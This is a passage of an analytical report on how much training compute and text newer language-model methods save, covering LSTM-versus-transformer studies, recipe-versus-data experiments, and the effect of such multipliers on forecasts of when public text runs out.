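The highest multipliers come from comparing finished models that different developers trained on different text. *IMU-1* (Grigorev, 2026) describes a model with 430 million parameters, trained on 72 billion tokens. The model averaged 57.4 percent on five tests, close to the 58.6 percent of SmolLM2-360M, which Hugging Face trained on 4 trillion tokens, or 56 times as much text.

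But SmolLM2-360M had more than 11,000 tokens per parameter, so the last few trillion tokens can't have added much. When more text helps so little, any other advantage looks like an enormous saving of text. IMU-1 has 19 percent more parameters, and by the 2022 constants, a model with 360 million parameters and 4 trillion tokens would need 2.7 times as much text to make up for that difference alone. The later stages of IMU-1's training also used increasingly strict filters, synthetic textbooks, and examples written as instructions and answers, which can help a small model on tests.

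Grigorev also reports a fairer comparison, with the same model size, tokens and number of steps, in which his changes to the design and optimizer lowered the training loss from 2.438 to 2.328. By the 2022 constants, this corresponds to a token speedup of about 3.5 if the runs used 72 billion tokens, or 2.5 if they used 29 billion, the length of the first stage. Some of this speedup may still come from a difference in tuning, but it is a much closer estimate of the recipe's contribution than the factor of 56.

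Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore, claims a larger saving. According to The Indian Express, its HRM-Text model has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion tokens, 100 to 900 times fewer than models such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama. The company says the model scored 60.7 percent on MMLU and 84.5 percent on GSM8K, similar to some models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and that training cost about $1,500.

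HRM-Text has an unusual design that processes its input repeatedly in a slow and a fast loop, but its training data was also unusual. Its 40 billion training tokens were all pairs of instructions and responses, which resemble test questions much more than ordinary web pages do. Larger models often write such pairs, and the small model's token count leaves out the text those models learned from. Researchers would have to train an ordinary transformer on the same pairs to find out how much the design contributes. Sapient describes HRM-Text as a proof of concept.

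Other start-ups have announced goals rather than results. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to develop models that need far less text, possibly without the gradient-based training that nearly all current models use. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, was seeking $500 million to $1 billion for Core Automation, which aims to develop models that need 100 times less data.

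Flapping Airplanes estimates that current models train on 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much data as people learn from. A simple calculation gives roughly the lower figure. Researchers often estimate that a person learns language from up to about 100 million words, and a model trained on 15 trillion tokens sees 150,000 times that number. But the word count leaves out what people learn by seeing and doing, so the ratio doesn't show how little text a language model could learn from.

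## Improvements that pay more in larger runs

A small test can also underestimate a method whose multiplier grows with the size of the run. The small gain that remained after tuning in Xin's study of weight decay may be one example. The transformer is a far larger one. It replaced the LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time and carries along a summary of the earlier tokens.

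### Taking a modern model apart

Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times as compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which improvements were responsible. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and tried several learning rates each time. Then they measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

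| Newer component | Older component | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate decay | Other common schedules | below 1.05 |

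Position encodings give the model the order of the tokens, and activation functions determine how strongly each unit in a layer responds to its input.

The gains were smaller in combination than the table suggests. Going back to the old activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule together should have multiplied the compute needed by 3.55. The measured factor was 1.33 by the fitted scaling curves, or 2.7 by individual training curves. For the full change from an LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the parts of a modern model depend on one another, so that replacing one with its predecessor hurts more than adding the newer part originally helped.

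Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the researchers took estimates from other papers: about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### A steeper curve for transformers

To see whether the missing gains appear only in larger runs, Gundlach and colleagues trained a series of models of each design. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million, with 40 training tokens per parameter. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design, assumed a limiting loss of 1.9 for all of them, and fitted the remaining loss to the training compute C:

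LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^−0.067

Early transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 · C^−0.089

Modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^−0.093

Even in these tiny experiments, the modern transformer's efficiency multiplier over the LSTM grew from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4.

The first two formulas give the multiplier for an early transformer trained with compute C:

m(C) = (39.7 / 74.9)^(1/0.067) · C^(0.089/0.067 − 1)

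The exponent of C is about 0.33, so every tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubles the multiplier. It is about 14 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 62 at 10¹⁸ and 1,300 at 10²². Nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to check the last figure.

### The growing cost of a wrong proportion

The other large gain came from a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and text. In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. For a run of 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. Other researchers traced the difference to the small size of Kaplan's models, the omission of embedding tables from the parameter count, and a fixed-length warmup.

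Gundlach and colleagues used the 2022 scaling law to calculate how much compute the Kaplan rule wastes. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the rule does about as well as the Chinchilla proportions. At 10²² FLOP, a run with the Chinchilla proportions needs 3.4 times less compute, and at 10²⁴ FLOP about 18 times less. The multiplier grows because the same planning mistake wastes a larger share of the compute in larger runs. The calculation assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

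For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues put the training compute of a notable model at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Their estimates for that amount are as follows:

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan proportions | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan to Chinchilla proportions | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts design and smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
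| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The multipliers multiply together, so the shares are based on their logarithms, and a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88 percent of the total. The total leaves out data and tokenizers, and is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

### How firm the total is

The total depends heavily on the difference between the exponents for LSTMs and transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues made that difference 25 percent smaller or larger, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The abstract of their 2026 conference version gives 6,930, about twice the revised figure. The share of the gain attributed to changes that depend on scale is much more stable, at close to 90 percent in both versions.

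The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 extrapolates the curves over five orders of magnitude. Anson Ho, whose earlier estimate the study tried to explain, raises this objection in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He adds that the multiplier's growth might change at higher compute.

The LSTMs in this comparison could also have been less well tuned than the transformers. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. In one of their tests, an LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the dropout settings recommended in 2017 and 5.9 without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They used the better setting, but others they didn't try might further narrow the gap with transformers or change the LSTM's exponent.

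### Progress measured from different starting points

When a multiplier grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train the same modern mixture-of-experts design every year, with about four times as much compute each time. Its multiplier over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year because each run is larger than the last. Its multiplier over an ordinary transformer stays at 2, if the mixture-of-experts gain is constant. Progress therefore looks exponential when measured against LSTMs, even though the design hasn't changed.

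The rate of improvement also depends on the compute at which researchers compare the methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, illustrates this with figures from an earlier version of the LSTM study. As compute grew along its historical path, methods became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, they became only 155 times as efficient, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the switch to transformers.

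Even the gain from mixture-of-experts models may depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grew with compute. One estimated a multiplier of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimated 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but both are well above the 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

In an informal analysis, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that the usual estimates greatly overstate how much inventions since 2018 have contributed, because those estimates depend on the baseline. If transformers were ten times further ahead of LSTMs in 2025 than in 2018, a study that starts from LSTMs would count that factor of ten as new progress. Byrnes guesses that all other changes to the learning method since 2018 add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year. He says he is not an expert on training language models,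 and he couldn't put a number on methods that let models handle longer texts.

### Better methods or better text

Other researchers think that progress came mainly from data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues this by comparing two models. Qwen3 (2025) has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 (2023) but does far better on tests. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's larger training set, which contains much more synthetic text on mathematics, code and other tested subjects. Developers never released a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's type of data, so a gain from data is easy to mistake for a gain from size or design.

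Ho finds this plausible because the designs of models from different years look too similar to explain the measured gains. At a tenfold gain per year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as compute-efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He also points out that models improved in the year before he wrote, although training compute had grown little. Better data can explain that improvement, but methods that help only in larger runs can't.

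The LSTM study doesn't rule out a large role for data, since it measured loss on a fixed collection of web text. A training set full of mathematics problems could greatly improve a model's test scores without helping it predict ordinary web pages. Some readers attributed the remaining gap between the study's total and the earlier estimate to data. Alex Fogelson, a co-author, replied that the study makes no such claim and was not meant to explain improvements in what models can do.

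Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In 2026, a small open project called nanochat trained a model for $73, about 600 times less, that matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, more efficient programming for 2.5 and better data for 8. These four numbers are guesses that fit the total, but someone could test them by training models with different combinations of the old and new components.

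### Seven recipes and seven collections of text

Millidge had proposed an experiment that would train old and new designs on old and new text. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran a version of it, and the Dwarkesh Podcast site published the results in September 2026. They chose one open training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections range from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb.

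They trained the combinations with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the same tokenizer, batch size and context length. For each combination and compute budget, they looked for the best balance of parameters and tokens. Losses on different collections aren't comparable, so they judged the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text had a compute multiplier of 12.0 over the oldest, or 1.51× a year, and the newest recipe had a multiplier of 3.7, or 1.24× a year. The two together gave a gain of 1.57× a year.

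A gain of 1.57× a year comes to about 15× over six years, but multiplying the two separate gains, 12.0× and 3.7×, gives 44×. Patel and Han conclude that the recipe and data gains are mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. Measured as compute savings, however, the combined gain is only a third of the product, a shortfall similar to the one for the components in the LSTM study. One possible reason is that the new recipe and text together need only about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the old score, and a new recipe may help less in such a small run. Noise in the test scores could also contribute.

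The joint rate is only about half the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. Patel and Han give several reasons why their figure may be too low:

- Some changes help mainly in large runs or with long texts. Examples are the extra normalization in OLMo-2 and the NeoX design, which computes two parts of each layer at the same time.
- Other changes make a finished model cheaper to run and therefore don't show up as savings in training.
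- All models used the same tokenizer, so better tokenizers couldn't contribute.
- The result depends on which recipe and text collection stand for each year, and on the choice of tests.

They also did only limited tuning of the learning rate and expect the real uncertainty about the recipes to be greater than their error bars show.

The experiment also excludes by design the two changes that contribute most in the LSTM study. Its oldest recipe is already a transformer, and every recipe used its best balance of parameters and text. The factor of 3.7 therefore measures progress among transformers with that balance, not the gains from all model research since LSTMs.

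According to Patel and Han, much of the later work on models made larger runs possible, for example by keeping gradients stable and memory use manageable. Such a change may have a compute multiplier of 1 on a small model that would have trained well anyway. A large run may not finish without it, and a compute multiplier can't measure that benefit.

The share that came from data could also be smaller in frontier runs. Patel and Han give the same two reasons as the filtering studies, spare capacity and repetition. Their tests also favour some collections over others. The Pile, which contains scientific papers, program code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The 12.0× measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP may therefore shrink in larger runs while the 3.7× grows, and the experiment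 doesn't show how the two compare at 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Sorting methods by their dependence on compute

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2025) tried to sort individual methods by whether they need large runs. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, they call a method compute-independent if its benefit does not change with scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at low compute but helps greatly at high compute.

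They used published results to estimate multipliers of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, and classified both as compute-dependent. They estimated multipliers of about 1.7 each for rotary position encoding and layer normalization, which they classified as compute-independent. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a co-author concludes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

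They then tested five methods on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps. Two of the methods, sparse attention and multi-query attention, change the attention layers, and both were classified as compute-dependent. Sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier tokens. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share the stored information that they normally keep separately. A third method, FlashAttention, performs ordinary attention with fewer transfers to and from slow memory.

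| Method | Classification | Multiplier, 50 million parameters | Multiplier, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three combined | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

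Sanderson and colleagues take the rise in the first two multipliers as support for their classification. But neither multiplier exceeds 1, so the experiment shows less harm on the larger model but no gain. Meanwhile, the combined multiplier of the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, little of the 3.48 would remain in a commercial model.

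Some of the figures also contradict each other. The paper calculates a method's multiplier by dividing the baseline's 50,000 steps by the number of steps the method needs to match the baseline's final loss. On the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the baseline, so it must have matched the baseline within 50,000 steps. Its multiplier should therefore be at least 1, but the paper reports 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem. FlashAttention calculates the same result as ordinary attention, so its multiplier should be exactly 1, and any difference from 1 gives an idea of the noise. FlashAttention did save time, and it saved more on the larger model, where training took 320 minutes instead of 484.

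The classification therefore rests mostly on the published results, which are also weak evidence that the gains depend on compute. The researchers did not test the transformer against an older design, and they left out mixture-of-experts models because they were too demanding for the experiment. The upper estimate of 11 for mixture-of-experts models comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Those models also differ in data, chips and many other parts of their design. Josephson acknowledges that the classifications are based on small experiments and a reading of the literature, rather than on tests at many sizes.

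### What a small run can predict

Researchers may be able to discover and evaluate a method in small runs even if it helps most in large ones. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the two transformers in the original 2017 paper took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The larger run used about 20 million times less compute than Grok 4, yet both models showed a clear advantage over earlier translation models. Gundlach and colleagues could see the advantage grow in even smaller runs. So although the transformer helps more at larger scales, its value was partly predictable from small runs.

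Developers can predict the main benefit of multi-query attention without training anything. While generating text, a model stores information about the earlier tokens for every attention head. If 32 heads share one set of this information, it takes a thirty-second of the memory, whatever the size of the model. The benefit was also measurable on a small model in the original experiments, where the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Sanderson and colleagues measured the effect on training, where the method isn't supposed to help, so a multiplier near 1 is weak evidence of how valuable it is.

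A single comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have shown no difference between the Kaplan rule for dividing compute and the better rule that Hoffmann and colleagues found, even though the Kaplan rule wastes most of the compute in a much larger run. Hoffmann and colleagues needed hundreds of runs of different sizes to find their rule. But researchers later traced the Kaplan rule's error partly to the uncounted embedding tables and the fixed warmup. Both were flaws in the small experiments, so more careful small experiments could have corrected much of the error.

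Other methods may give no useful signal in models below a certain size. After pretraining, for example, developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct solutions to problems. A model that never finds a correct solution gets no reward, so it learns nothing. An experiment on a model that small would show no gain and wouldn't indicate how much a larger model could gain. Forethought cites studies in which small models stopped improving much earlier than large ones, though it considers the evidence on how the gains scale inconclusive.

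Larger runs can make such methods easier to find. If a new design is 1,000 times as efficient as the old one at high compute, a poor implementation might still be 100 times as efficient, which researchers could hardly overlook. On a small model, the same design might be only 1.2 times as efficient, and a few badly chosen settings could hide that advantage, especially against a well-tuned baseline.

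A gain can also grow with compute even when the scaling exponents differ only slightly. Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes from the early to the modern transformer as scale-invariant because the exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, are so close. Taken literally, these exponents would raise the modern transformer's multiplier by only about 11 percent for every tenfold increase in compute, but would nearly double it over a millionfold increase.

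## How far forecasts can rely on published multipliers

Forecasters use efficiency multipliers to estimate what future amounts of compute or text will achieve. In the simplest case, they multiply two growth rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. If better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

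Policy proposals rely on the same kind of figure. Forethought cites a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold a year. After five years at that rate, a run at the limit could match one that uses 243 times as much compute today. If the compute needed halves only every 13 months, as Forethought estimates for training held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it could match one that uses about 25 times as much.

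Multipliers for text matter most to forecasts of when developers will run out of text. The best-known such forecast comes from Epoch AI.

### When public text runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projects that developers will train on a dataset of that size between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

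Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) explain the calculation in the full paper, which they have revised since its first version. Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which accounts for uncertainty in each of these numbers, gives a median of 510 trillion. They treat only 10 to 40 percent of this text as good enough for training, then multiply that amount by about 2 to 5 because models can learn from several passes over it. Keeping 25 percent of the median and multiplying by 3, for example, gives about 380 trillion. Their result is around 400 trillion, somewhat above the 300 trillion in the summary.

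For the demand, they start from the largest datasets of early 2024, which typically had about 10 trillion tokens, and give equal weight to two projections. One continues the historical growth of 2.4× a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9× to 3.0×). The other starts from a forecast of training compute C and assumes 20 tokens per parameter, so the dataset has

D = √(20 · C / 6)

tokens. At 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, this gives about 410 trillion tokens, so they expect text to run out when training runs reach roughly that size.

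Neither projection includes a term for models learning more from the same text. Villalobos and colleagues discuss data efficiency separately, among several ways around the shortage that include synthetic text and other types of data. They expect these methods to succeed because developers will spend more on them as text becomes scarce.

A forecaster can therefore apply a data-efficiency multiplier to the projection, but must avoid counting the benefit of repeated text twice. The 300 trillion token figure already includes an increase to account for training on the same text several times. A multiplier measured against a baseline trained on each document only once would count part of that increase again. Kim and colleagues' ensemble result mostly avoids this problem because their baseline is also trained on repeated text.

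The June 2024 projection replaced a 2022 forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Two findings explain the four-year change: carefully filtered web pages can be as useful as books and scientific papers, and several passes over the same text do little harm. Epoch's page still gives the 2024 figures. *Trends in AI* lists neither a stock of text nor a date when it will run out, although the dashboard's June 2024 edition, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, had a section on training data. We can't tell from the omission whether Epoch would still choose the same date.

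Datasets have grown about as fast as the projection implied. A table compiled by Epoch AI lists 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 and 36 trillion for Qwen3 a year later, 2.4 times as many. But some of Qwen3's text is synthetic and doesn't draw on the stock of human-written text. The table also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. That would be far ahead of the projection, but the figure looks doubtful because a smaller model released at the same time has 23 trillion.

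### How much a multiplier delays the date

Suppose the largest dataset has D₀ tokens today and grows g-fold every year. After t years, it has D₀ · gᵗ tokens, and text runs out when this equals the stock. With a method that reaches the same result with m times less text, developers need only D₀ · gᵗ / m tokens, so the date moves back by

delay = ln m / ln g

years. The table compares three figures from earlier in the report: Kim and colleagues' fitted limit for ensembles, the cautious estimate for a warm-up on brackets at 3 billion parameters, and Muon's speedup at 1.2 billion parameters. The growth rate of 2.5 is illustrative, 2.4 is the historical rate in Epoch's projection, and 3.7 is the rate Epoch gives with its table of datasets.

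| Multiplier | Growth of 2.4× a year | Growth of 2.5× a year | Growth of 3.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.17 (ensembles) | 1.9 years | 1.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 1.27 (warm-up on brackets) | 0.27 years | 0.26 years | 0.18 years |
| 1.1 (Muon) | 0.11 years | 0.10 years | 0.07 years |

Demand grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, so even the largest multiplier delays the date when demand exhausts the stock by less than two years. Muon's multiplier of 1.1 delays it by about five weeks. Estimates of the stock vary by a factor of 10, which is equivalent to 2.6 years of growth in demand. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding the private text on social media and in messaging apps would raise the raw stock to some 3,000 trillion tokens but delay the date by only about a year and a half.

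By the same formula, a run at 5 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters uses √5, or about 2.2, times as many tokens for the same compute. With tokens per run growing 2.4× a year, that brings the date forward by 0.9 years, close to the one year that Villalobos and colleagues get from their full model.

The formula treats the multiplier as a one-time improvement that every large developer adopts and that works equally well at every scale. An improvement that recurs every year has a much larger effect. If the amount of text developers needed for the same result fell by a factor of 1.6 each year, an annual growth factor of 2.4 would fall to 1.5, and the remaining time would more than double.

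It also assumes that developers will use the gain to train on less text. They may instead train on all the text they have to get a better model. The text would then run out on the original date, but the shortage would not hold back progress until later.

Progress also doesn't stop once developers have used all the text, because they can still train larger models on it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before the gains level off. At fivefold growth a year, compute takes nearly three years to grow that much, so training larger models on the same text could matter more than a multiplier of 5.17.

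### Progress inferred from released models

Forecasters who want a yearly rate of improvement usually infer it from models that developers have released. Ho and colleagues did this by estimating how fast better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text. Since compute is proportional to the product of the two, the growth rates add up, and the doubling times are related by

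1 / T_compute = 1 / T_parameters + 1 / T_text

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. In his 2026 reassessment for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the paper's joint first author, rounds the central estimate to 3× and gives a much wider interval of 1.5× to 64×, which the researchers calculated after updating their data.

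Ho's own best guess is now about 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. This guess covers all of training, including the stages after pretraining, so it isn't simply a correction of the 3×. It also takes into account later studies, whose main estimates range from 3× to 16× a year. Ho doesn't put much trust in any exact figure.

One reason for his caution is an objection from Parker Whitfill, a co-author of one of the later studies. Ho and colleagues had assumed that all developers have equally good methods and data at any given time. Whitfill argued that this assumption is wrong and could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth rates could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimates.

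Estimates based on released models can also overstate progress. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, researchers usually count only the small model's compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute to train. If BERT's own training compute is left out, this looks like a gain of more than 30×. Developers may also choose training data that raises scores on well-known tests without helping as much elsewhere.

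Despite its problems, inferring progress from released models has an important advantage over multiplying the gains that papers report. Developers have already combined the methods at the size they wanted, so the result reflects any overlap between gains and any methods that failed. Multiplying the speedups of about 2× claimed for eight optimizers would imply that training could be about 256 times as fast, even though a developer can use only one optimizer for any given matrix.

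Even the method based on released models is unreliable over long periods. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold gain over nine years, but they never directly observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

### Mistakes in applying a multiplier

A forecaster who assumes a compute multiplier reduces the amount of training text needed can get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose a new design halves the compute per token and changes nothing else. With the same compute, the developer can do a run that is effectively twice as large. Under the Chinchilla proportions, that run uses √2 times as much text, so if text use grows 2.4-fold a year, the supply runs out nearly five months sooner.

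Villalobos and colleagues come close to this mistake when they suggest that data efficiency may be improving fast enough to make up for the shortage of text. They cite a yearly gain in compute efficiency of 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5×, almost the same as the yearly growth in dataset size. But the gain would offset that growth only if it came entirely from needing less text, and they acknowledge that they don't know what share did. If half of the 0.4 orders of magnitude did, the saving in text would be about 1.6× a year.

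Estimates of how much of the gain comes from more efficient use of data are unstable. Ho reports that this accounted for most of the gain in his team's analysis, but that small changes in the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. The analysis also can't show whether the improvement came from methods that learn more from the same text or from a switch to better text, and only new learning methods would get more out of an existing collection.

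Gains can also overlap. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the combined gain was well below the product of the individual gains. Forecasters can also double-count growth in compute. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a company whose chips run at 60 percent of their maximum speed. It buys more chips, and the speed drops to 40 percent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then rewrite the software and get back to 60 percent. They may call this a multiplier of 1.5, but a forecaster who has already counted the new chips at 60 percent would count the same gain twice by including it.

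Several frontier developers already train with Muon, so its speedup over AdamW doesn't measure how much they still have to gain. Similarly, a forecast that assumes efficiency will keep improving by 3× a year already includes the normal arrival of new optimizers and better data. Forecasters can add a newly published method only if they have reason to think it is better than the usual year's improvements.

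The last mistake is to apply a multiplier far outside the range in which researchers measured it. Kim and colleagues trained on at most 1.6 billion distinct tokens, and the stock of text in Epoch's projection is nearly 200,000 times as large. The method may also need more compute than will be available. By Baron and colleagues' formula, with 100 trillion distinct tokens, a second ensemble member would become worthwhile only at about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is more than 100 times what Epoch expects a training run to use when the text runs out. This result is also an enormous extrapolation, but applying the 5.17 multiplier to Epoch's projection is just as large a one, and it leaves out the compute required.

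### Methods that laboratories keep secret

Published figures could also be lower than the gains frontier developers can achieve. The largest companies have the most compute for testing new methods at scale and good commercial reasons to keep the best ones secret. In a 2025 statement that Byrnes quotes, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly discovers compute multipliers, many around 1.2×, some around 2×, and a few around 10×. He guessed that they combine to about 4× a year, whereas his team had estimated 1.68× a year in 2020.

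Byrnes doubts Amodei's estimate of 4× a year, which would compound to about 16,000× over seven years. He suspects that it includes work on new chips that forecasters would already count as hardware progress. But he acknowledges that Amodei knows far more about training language models than he does.

Even if Amodei is right, secret methods don't make a published method more effective. They are a reason to expect faster overall progress, and estimates based on released models already include much of their effect. If a lab has a secret method that solves the same problem as a published one, the published method will help it less than it helped the academic baseline. Amodei's figures are also compute multipliers, so they don't measure how much text the companies save.

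Evidence from inside the companies also supports caution about small experiments. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A company could therefore have several valuable secret methods and many more that it has rejected.

Forethought adds that if larger runs make new methods feasible, future progress could differ greatly from the historical rate. This is a reason to widen a forecast's intervals, but not to raise the multiplier for any existing method.

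### Three claims graded

The table grades three published claims by the strength of their evidence. Each range shows the savings in training text, relative to a well-tuned AdamW recipe, that a forecaster could reasonably assume for a frontier training run around the time text becomes scarce. The ranges are judgements, not confidence intervals, and someone else could read the same evidence somewhat differently.

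| | Muon instead of AdamW | Ensembles with strong weight decay | Warm-up on brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published multiplier | 2 | 5.17 | 1.5 |
| Baseline | Too low a learning rate in the original claim, well tuned in later tests | Well tuned | Initialization may be too weak |
| Budget | Equal tokens, but steps can take longer | Unlimited compute by design | Small extra cost |
| Range of sizes | Tuned comparisons up to 1.2 billion parameters | Up to 1.4 billion parameters per model and 1.6 billion distinct tokens | Up to 7 billion parameters, and runs of up to 100 billion tokens |
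| Trend | Falls with model size, though better settings recover part of the gain | Roughly constant over an eightfold range of text | Unclear |
| Independent replication | Yes, but with a smaller gain | Yes, on small collections | Mixed, with no gain against a better baseline |
| Defensible range | 1.0 to 1.3 | 1 to 2 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Delay at growth of 2.4× a year | 0 to 0.3 years | 0 to 0.8 years | 0 to 0.2 years |

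Muon has the strongest evidence. Several groups have found a gain over a reasonable baseline, and Muon has worked in models far larger than those in the tuned comparisons. The upper limit of 1.3 for its multiplier comes from tests with Hyperball at 1.2 billion parameters. The lower limit is 1.0 because, without Hyperball, the measured advantage at that size was close to the noise, and because nobody has published an equally careful comparison at the frontier. A multiplier of 2 would require a poorly tuned baseline. For a developer who already uses Muon, the multiplier is 1.

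For ensembles, the range of multipliers depends heavily on the amount of text. With plenty of compute but only a few hundred million or a few billion tokens in a field, a multiplier of 2 to 5 is defensible, given the results of Kim and colleagues and Q Labs.

The range starts at 1 because developers probably won't have enough compute to train such ensembles on the whole web's text when that text first runs out. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would close the 100-fold gap in Baron and colleagues' formula in about three years, so some of the benefit could arrive early in the 2030s. The upper limit of 2 is roughly what Kim and colleagues achieved with strong weight decay and a single large model. This limit is generous because their model had seven parameters for every token of text. At that ratio, 100 trillion tokens would require a model with 700 trillion parameters, which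 no developer could train.

The warm-up on brackets has the weakest evidence, even though researchers have tested it on larger models than they used for the ensembles. The reported multiplier of 1.27 to 1.33 at 3 billion parameters might not hold with a better initialization, so the upper limit is slightly below that range. A multiplier of 1, or no gain, is the safer assumption until someone repeats the experiment with a better baseline.

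Multiplying the three published figures gives 15.5, which would delay the exhaustion of text by 3.1 years at a growth rate of 2.4 times per year. Multiplying the upper limits of the three ranges, without deducting for overlap, gives about 3.1, or a delay of 1.3 years. The lower limits give no delay.
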